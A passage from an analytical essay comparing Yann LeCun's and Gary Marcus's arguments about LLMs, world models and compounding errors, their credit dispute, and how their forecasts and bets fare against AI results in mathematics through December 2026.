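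This concedes something to Marcus. At the 2017 debate, LeCun had reportedly answered that none of the ten items on Marcus's list needed to be innate. The tenth was a capacity for cost-benefit analysis, and a planner that chooses actions to minimize a fixed cost function comes close to that. The eighth was causality, and the world model has separate inputs for the state and the action, a format LeCun calls causal. In *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, Marcus counted the division into modules as innate structure too. But LeCun had accepted innate rewards as early as February 2018, in his discussion with Manning. And the design includes no built-in knowledge that the world contains objects, places or enduring individuals, so in Marcus's notation, LeCun allowed for plenty of *a* and *r* but kept *k*, innate knowledge, close to zero.

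Researchers at Meta later tested the whole loop on robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, without any data on actions. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that took the arm's movements into account. Given a picture of the goal, the system searched for movements whose predicted result resembled it. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories from which it had no training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that a model trained mostly on video can help a robot act. For these tasks, however, the researchers gave the robot a series of intermediate pictures, so they did the high-level planning that LeCun wanted the machine to do.

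### The quarrel over credit

In the September 2022 interview LeCun also dismissed Marcus as a psychologist who had done good experimental work but had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on it. The claim about papers was false, and ZDNET added a correction listing five that Marcus had supplied, including work on how a machine might reason about containers with very incomplete information. In a follow-up interview, *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), ZDNET's interviewer apologised to Marcus for not checking the claim. Marcus said LeCun had never apologised publicly.

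By then Marcus had himself accused LeCun of repeating his arguments without credit, in a series of paired quotations published the day after LeCun's interview appeared. In the pair with the most similar wording, LeCun had told ZDNET that "we built this ladder, but we want to go to the moon", and Marcus had written in 2012 that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". But Marcus had introduced the line as an old parable, so either man could have taken it from elsewhere. Other pairs matched less closely. For example, Marcus paired LeCun's view that reinforcement learning would never be enough with his own narrower remark from 2018 that people should not credit it with learning concepts.

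Marcus had a better claim to priority on language models than on world models. LeCun dismissed his criticism of GPT-2 in 2019, but three years later was saying much the same about LLMs in general without mentioning him. LeCun had called for world models in 2017, before the 2019 book and 2020 article that Marcus cites for his own priority. Both men came to the idea late. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus himself traced it to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s and to work from 1990 by the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.

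Schmidhuber had also complained about the 2022 paper. LeCun replied that publishing an idea without experiments or theory and then claiming the field was "flag-planting". In his view, someone with an idea still has a lot to do to make it work on a toy problem, then on a real one, and then explain why it works. He added that he claimed no priority for most of the paper, but Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had listed his "main original contributions". LeCun's standard is a reasonable way to divide credit for an invention, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the person who first made a criticism, since a criticism needs no working system.

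The argument worsened in November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. LeCun promoted it, critics showed that it produced convincing falsehoods, and Meta withdrew it after three days. At the end of the month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was enormously successful. LeCun then began posting about the limits of LLMs, and Marcus said he could have written the posts himself.

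Marcus has since argued that LeCun turned sharply against LLMs only once ChatGPT had eclipsed Meta. Marcus is right that LeCun's tone changed, but LeCun had already made his main objection on Facebook in 2020, and again in the essay and the interview that came out before Galactica. Rivalry may have affected how forcefully he argued, but it cannot have been the source of the objection.

LeCun eventually asked Marcus on LinkedIn "what idea" he was supposed to have adopted. Marcus answered in his open letter with a list that included data hunger, poor reasoning, common sense and innate structure, and offered to link to any rebuttal. In November 2025 he accused LeCun of "plagiarism of ideas", which the US Office of Research Integrity defines as appropriating someone's idea without giving credit. In 2022, however, Marcus had declined to make that accusation because he thought LeCun had probably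 reached his conclusions honestly. If so, LeCun failed to cite earlier work without taking ideas from it. Marcus also wrote that LeCun rarely mentions the people who worked on convolutional networks before him, but at least one set of LeCun's slides names Kunihiko Fukushima, the first predecessor Marcus listed, as an inspiration.

### Do errors compound?

In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a more formal reason for thinking that LLMs could not be made reliable. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce their output one piece, or token, at a time, with each token conditioned on those before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still right is then

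P = (1 − e)^n

By LeCun's calculation, if each token has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. He concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, because most tokens are easy and only a few involve real decisions. If only 10 tokens in an answer of 1,000 are risky, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

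Errors are also not always final. A model can notice a wrong step, say so and correct it. Suppose that it does this with probability r at each step after going wrong, and let p be the long-run proportion of steps at which it is on track. In the long run it must leave the track as often as it returns, so p·e = (1 − p)·r, which gives

p = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, p levels off at about 95% after roughly twenty tokens, however long the answer is. When r is zero, the model never recovers and p falls to zero, as LeCun expected.

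The values of e and r are illustrative, so neither calculation measures a real system. Being on track 95% of the time is also not good enough for some purposes. Errors matter to someone who relies on every sentence of a legal brief, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to restore it. But the reply does refute the claim that long answers *must* fail. Only tests of long tasks can show how often models go wrong and how well they recover.

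LeCun later allowed that there might be another solution. In LeCun and Manyika, he limits his criticism to "pure" LLMs and notes that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. He calls this a primitive form of search. In his own example of 100 tokens, ten attempts and a perfect checker would raise the chance of a right answer from 37% to about 99%. He would rather search in an abstract space of representations than among strings of words, but he accepts that a computer can test a program by running it and can check a proof.

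### From Meta to AMI Labs

Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November 2025 that he was leaving. By December he was seeking money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris-based company that would build world models. Fortune (2025) reported that he would be executive chairman and that Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology company Nabla, would run it. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In June it still had no product and only about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs says its intended uses include factory control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare.

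On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study of a small model with good training data. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* that the model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. The result supports the view LeCun and Marcus already shared, that size alone is not enough. It is much weaker evidence that a small model of this kind could do the work people now give to LLMs. In May other researchers close to LeCun had published a benchmark on which existing world models proved brittle, according to Tech Times.

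Marcus mostly took LeCun's side over the departure. In January 2026 he wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that LeCun was right to pursue his own vision and that the field badly needed new approaches, but he doubted that LeCun's approach would succeed.

### Where they agree and differ in 2026

LeCun accepts that generative prediction works for language, though his remarks about LLMs can sound like a rejection of the whole technology. In 2024 he called them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence (The Next Web, 2024), and in April 2026 he said the industry's hope of reaching that level with LLMs was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). But in slides from 2024, he wrote that generative prediction works for "text and other discrete modalities" (LeCun, 2024). In March 2026 his company, AMI Labs, called such methods "astonishingly successful"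 for language in its statement *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), and said they fail on sensor data, which is continuous, noisy and often unpredictable.

He repeated the distinction in September 2026 at the European Conference on Computer Vision. In Leiphone's Chinese transcript, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he accepts that AI can write code and win mathematical olympiads, but asks where the household robot is, and the car that can drive itself anywhere. This version of his position is compatible with almost any success in mathematics or programming, where the data are sequences of discrete symbols. But it fits badly with his 2023 argument about compounding errors, which should have done the most damage in long programs and proofs.

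LeCun still maintained that no system trained on text alone would reach human-level intelligence, and supported this with an estimate. The public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. Over the roughly 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years of life, that also comes to about 10^14 bytes. So a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as the largest LLM, and almost none of it is text.

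The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. LeCun himself argues for JEPA on the grounds that most of the detail in video should be discarded. People who are blind from birth also receive far less visual data and still learn to reason as well as anyone else.

On the main questions the two men now stand as follows:

| Question | LeCun | Marcus |
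|---|---|---|
| Will scaling LLMs be enough for human-level AI? | No | No |
| Does AI need a world model? | Yes | Yes |
| What form should it take? | Representations that a neural network learns | Explicit, structured knowledge that a program can look up |
| How should the system reason? | By searching for actions that lower a cost | By formal reasoning combined with neural networks |
| What should designers build in? | Modules, drives and a way of learning | Also some knowledge and operations over variables |

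Marcus and LeCun agree about what LLMs lack but disagree about how to supply it, much as they did in 2017. LeCun told ZDNET that he did not know how to add symbolic reasoning to neural networks, and hoped that his design would "do the same thing without explicit symbol manipulation". Marcus thinks a world model must hold directly retrievable facts about time, space, causality, people and objects, because a system needs these to reason formally and to avoid making things up. He agrees that AI needs world models, but describes JEPA as another opaque network under that name.

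If a cup is hidden behind a box, Marcus would want the machine to have a record of that particular cup and its location, which any part of the system could consult. LeCun would accept a list of numbers that no person can read, if the machine can use it to predict that lifting the box will reveal the cup. His version is easier to learn from video, and the robot experiments suggest that it can guide simple actions. But Marcus's old argument about the training space applies to it as well. A planner can evaluate a sequence of actions that nobody has ever tried, and the plan is only as good as the network's prediction of the result. Searching for the best plan can make the problem worse, because the planner will favour actions whose results the network wrongly predicts to be good.

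## Whose predictions have held up?

Both men underestimated what large language models could do by December 2026, but each also made forecasts that have held up. The table lists claims whose dates are known, along with what would count against each.

| Claim | Date | What would count against it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: none of Marcus's ten items needs to be innate | October 2017 | An item that no general learner can acquire from data | Open |
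| LeCun: the next revolution will not come from supervised learning | November 2017 | A breakthrough that rests mainly on human labels | Right |
| LeCun: convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years | February 2018 | Vision systems that still need convolution in 2028 | Not yet due, partly right so far |
| LeCun: "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence" | August 2022 | A text-only system with roughly human abilities | Open |
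| LeCun: errors compound, so LLMs need a major redesign to become reliable | 2023 | LLMs that get very long tasks right | Wrong about long tasks in general |
| Marcus: he will eat his "proverbial hat" if a deep network can invent mathematics and astronomy | November 2018 | Such a network | Nobody has met the challenge, but AI has come far closer than he expected |
| Marcus: there is no reason to expect everyday reasoning from deep learning | December 2018 | Networks that answer ordinary questions about everyday life | Wrong |
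| Marcus: the field "may already be running into scaling limits" | March 2022 | Large further gains in reasoning | Wrong about the near term, open about scale alone |
| Marcus: AI will not pass three of his five tests by 2029 | June 2022 | Three passes | Not yet due |
| Marcus: AI will not manage eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Eight successes | Not yet due |
| Marcus: no single system will manage more than four of those ten by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Five successes | Probably right |

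### What LeCun expected of learning

LeCun's best forecast was about supervised learning. LLMs get most of their knowledge from self-supervised learning, and developers use human judgements mainly afterwards, to turn the model into a useful assistant. He wrongly expected self-supervised learning to succeed first with video.

LeCun's remarks on convolution at Stanford have also held up fairly well. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has to learn from data how patches in different places relate to one another. It did slightly worse than comparable ConvNets after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. That is roughly what LeCun had predicted for networks without built-in convolution. The result also fits Manning's view, because the built-in structure did help when data were scarce. The vision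 transformer still processes every patch with the same weights, so it keeps part of the structure built into ConvNets. Engineers also still use ConvNets, and "obsolete" may prove too strong a word for 2028.

The claim about the ten items is harder to score. Proofs consist of structured expressions and operations over variables, the second and third items on Marcus's list, so a network that writes correct new proofs at least behaves as if it has both abilities. But OpenAI has not published the architecture of the model that produced the largest batch of new proofs, so outsiders cannot rule out that its engineers built in something similar to these items. Items such as affordances and enduring individuals matter most to a machine with a body. The robot arm that Meta's researchers trained on video gives LeCun some support on those items, but picking up and placing objects is a small part of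 what a toddler knows about them.

His claim about language alone may never get a clean test. Developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and nobody has said how close a system must come to human intelligence to "approximate" it.

### Was there a wall?

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental*, a 2024 report card on his 2022 essay, Marcus granted that there had been "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4 and the video generator Sora, but said the essay had been about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them. Around the end of 2024 he told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that large training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them, and that others in the field had begun to agree about diminishing returns.

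AI has improved very quickly at mathematics since then. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but the result did not yet mean that AI would contribute to research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

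On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

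The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was a poor guide to what followed. The essay's narrower claim, that scale *alone* would not produce reliable reasoning, is still open. Developers have made models larger, changed their training methods, and given them tools, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed to its success in mathematics.

Marcus's forecast about common sense has held up less well. In his December 2018 essay for Nautilus, he described an experiment by Michael Alcorn and colleagues in which image classifiers often failed on familiar objects in unusual positions, such as an overturned school bus that one classifier labelled a snowplough. Marcus asked why anyone should think deep learning could reason about daily life, where it had "never shown any facility whatsoever", if it couldn't manage that. He added that it had no obvious way of taking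 in basic facts, such as that dogs have noses. Any current chatbot can state that dogs have noses and say what follows if one of them has a cold. It learned this from text, without a hand-entered database of facts.

The remaining question about the forecast is how reliable LLMs are. In 2014 Marcus proposed that an AI should be able to watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did, or why a line was funny. He told Hoffmann that LLMs might sometimes get this roughly right, but nowhere near as dependably as an ordinary viewer. Marcus set this standard four years before the Nautilus essay, so he didn't invent it in response to later improvements in AI, but it is much higher than "any facility whatsoever".

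### Long proofs and compounding errors

The October results also test LeCun's argument that errors compound. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens.

If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer for good, the chance of getting through a million tokens without such an error would be less than one in 10^4,000. But the model had some success on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. If every failure came from a compounding error, which is surely too harsh an assumption, and each attempt took a million tokens, the rate of fatal errors would be about 2.4 per million tokens.

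The model can hardly have been that close to perfect at every step. More likely, it made many mistakes and recovered from them, as mathematicians do when they try an idea and drop it. Some errors survived. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal in frontier mathematics.

LeCun had already said that his criticism of "pure" LLMs did not apply to systems that search among many candidate answers, and OpenAI has not said whether its model works that way. So whether he was right that only a major redesign could make long answers reliable depends on what counts as a redesign. His conclusion was wrong as a forecast of what people would be able to do with LLMs.

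### The hat

In his posts on the mathematics of autumn 2026, Marcus did not return to his promise to eat his hat, so readers have to decide for themselves whether he has to keep it.

The argument that he does depends on the word "invent". One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she complained that the paper was horribly written, but said it used a "completely new bizarre code" unlike those that specialists had tried.

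Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), by contrast, found a favourite construction of his own, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated to him. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Their creativity lay in applying a human idea where no human had applied it, which is also much of what mathematicians do.

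Marcus was less impressed by the Riemann proof, though he called it "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, that the proof is 250,000 pages long, and that, as far as he had heard, it had not yet produced a new technique or concept. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

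The comparison fits the October results badly. Leech and colleagues estimated that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying case after case. Most of the others were general proofs.

Taken literally, the challenge has not been met. OpenAI's model worked on problems that mathematicians had already stated, and inventing mathematics includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Nobody has shown a network that founded a science like astronomy either. But Marcus chose the example in 2018 because it seemed absurdly far away, and the mathematical half no longer seems that far.

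### The bets for 2027 and 2029

In the summer of 2022 Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, set out five tests, of which AI would have to pass three:

- understand films;
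- understand novels;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not replied when the article appeared, so this was an offer and not yet a bet.

Marcus did find an opponent in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The terms appear in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*:

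1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
2. do much the same for a new novel;
3. write brief biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases;
6. write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
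8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
9. make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. translate the proofs.

The seventh, eighth and ninth tasks allow little or no human involvement. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which the terms suggest means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The bet could therefore be worth taking for Marcus even if he thinks AI will probably succeed, and both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

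Marcus wins if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Judging its books and screenplays is a matter of taste, and if the judges reject both, he wins if AI fails any other task.

AI looks close to completing the tenth task. Under a later clarification, a system must translate into checkable form 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that rely on results already in formal libraries. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's Astra model solved the ten problems in August 2026 and afterwards put its own arguments into checkable form. By November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that this ability was changing the field. The judges will still want to see it work on other people's papers, and they will want someone to confirm that the formal statements mean the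 same as the originals. Nobody had confirmed this for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

The ninth task will be the hardest to judge. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the nearest equivalent. A single prompt surely counts as little human involvement, but the Riemann proof would fail on that point. The judges will have to settle whether a theorem is a "scientific discovery" and whether one that almost nobody has understood can shift a paradigm.

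Marcus is at greater risk of losing under the 2029 terms, because AI could fail the cooking task and still win by passing three others. If it passes the one on proofs, it needs only two of the three on films, novels and code.

Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2025. No panel ruled on it, but it was probably right. The three prize-level tasks were then well out of reach, so to prove him wrong one system would have had to solve five of the other seven, most of which demand reliability.

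Both sceptics' predictions about physical tasks have held up better, and in September 2026 LeCun could still point to the lack of a household robot. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in some cities. Marcus expects them to be common by 2029, but in fewer than half of the world's larger cities, according to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

### Do tool-using models vindicate hybrids?

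Marcus now argues that the best recent systems succeed because they are hybrids. YesPress' *Gary Marcus*, an unsigned profile, quotes him calling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", and says he credits its symbolic core. He gives similar credit for the Riemann proof to Lean, a program that checks proofs, and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics in Lean's language.

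Lean is certainly symbolic. It uses fixed, human-written rules to check whether each step of a proof in a formal language follows from earlier ones, then accepts the proof or reports an error. Hundreds of people or more wrote its library over many years. But Lean does not supply the idea for a difficult proof. In the AI systems that use Lean, a trained network has to choose a strategy, predict which intermediate results will help and write them down.

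How much credit the proof checker Lean deserves depends on when the system uses it. If a network finds an argument and Lean confirms it afterwards, Lean makes the result more trustworthy but does not help find it. The August results came about in roughly this order. Of the October problems, 58% had no complete Lean proof. If the network instead sends Lean repeated attempts and learns from the error messages, both help find the proof, and "hybrid" is a fair description. According to Marcus, Alpöge and Claude relied heavily on Lean.

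Developers can also use a checker during training, rewarding the network whenever Lean accepts its proof. A network trained this way might later work without Lean and still owe much of its skill to it. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed which of these things it did. He wrote that the model might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be checked. His complaint was justified, but without that disclosure he cannot claim the October results as a success for hybrids either.

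Some strong results came without symbolic tools. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access, and Google DeepMind said that its model worked entirely in natural language. A network can therefore do difficult mathematical reasoning without a symbolic program, which is more than Marcus had led readers to expect.

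Arithmetic is a better example for Marcus. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a network with 2 billion weights that was trained on 50 million arithmetic records and still made mistakes in multiplication. Even 70% accuracy would be useless, he wrote, since 47323 × 19223 is 909,690,029 and a close answer is still wrong. An ordinary calculator program gets this right every time with very little computation, and an LLM that can call one doesn't need to learn long multiplication.

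Puzzles also provide some evidence. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires working out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. It scored 13% on the public puzzles, at a cost of a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 32% on the contest leaderboard, better than either system alone. This supports hybrids, though combining two systems tends to help whenever they fail on different puzzles, even if both are neural.

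Marcus was right that networks would be more useful with symbolic tools, but that doesn't mean designers must build symbol manipulation into the network itself. A model that learns from examples to write programs and Lean proofs is close to what Browning and LeCun described in 2022, when they called symbols a cultural invention that a general learner can pick up.

Marcus's position is also hard to refute. In his 2001 book, as he recalled in Nautilus, he distinguished networks that implement operations over variables from those that don't, and claimed only that the second kind would fail. If a model succeeds with a tool, he can call it a hybrid, and if it succeeds without one, he can suppose that it has learned to implement the operations internally. The second explanation may be true, but only a study of the network's inner workings could show it.

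His more useful forecast is about where the progress will spread. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields. Medicine and business have nothing like Lean or mathlib, and he doubts the success will carry over. So far he has been right that the most spectacular results are in mathematics. Comparable discoveries in a field without an easy way to check answers would be strong evidence against him.

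### Money and danger

Both men have also predicted financial trouble. In June 2026 LeCun told CNBC that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026), who reported the remark in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, pointed out that LeCun's own company is selling an alternative. In November Marcus wrote that AI was not profitable enough to justify the investment in it. AI shares had fallen by then, which fits both forecasts, but share prices are poor evidence about what neural networks can learn.

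Marcus and LeCun held similar views of AI's limits but drew different conclusions about its dangers. In the years of AlphaGo's victories, LeCun said that machines had less general intelligence than a rat, and that he therefore saw no danger in the immediate or even the medium term. For more capable machines, he later proposed the guardrail costs in his planning design. Marcus thought the limits themselves were dangerous. He told Hoffmann that instructing an LLM not to lie doesn't reliably work, and in his bet with Brundage he added that rapid progress would worry him unless work on aligning AI with human values kept pace. The events of 2026 weaken LeCun's reasoning more than Marcus's, because LeCun inferred safety from how far off capable machines were, while Marcus's worry about unreliable machines becomes more pressing as people trust them with more.
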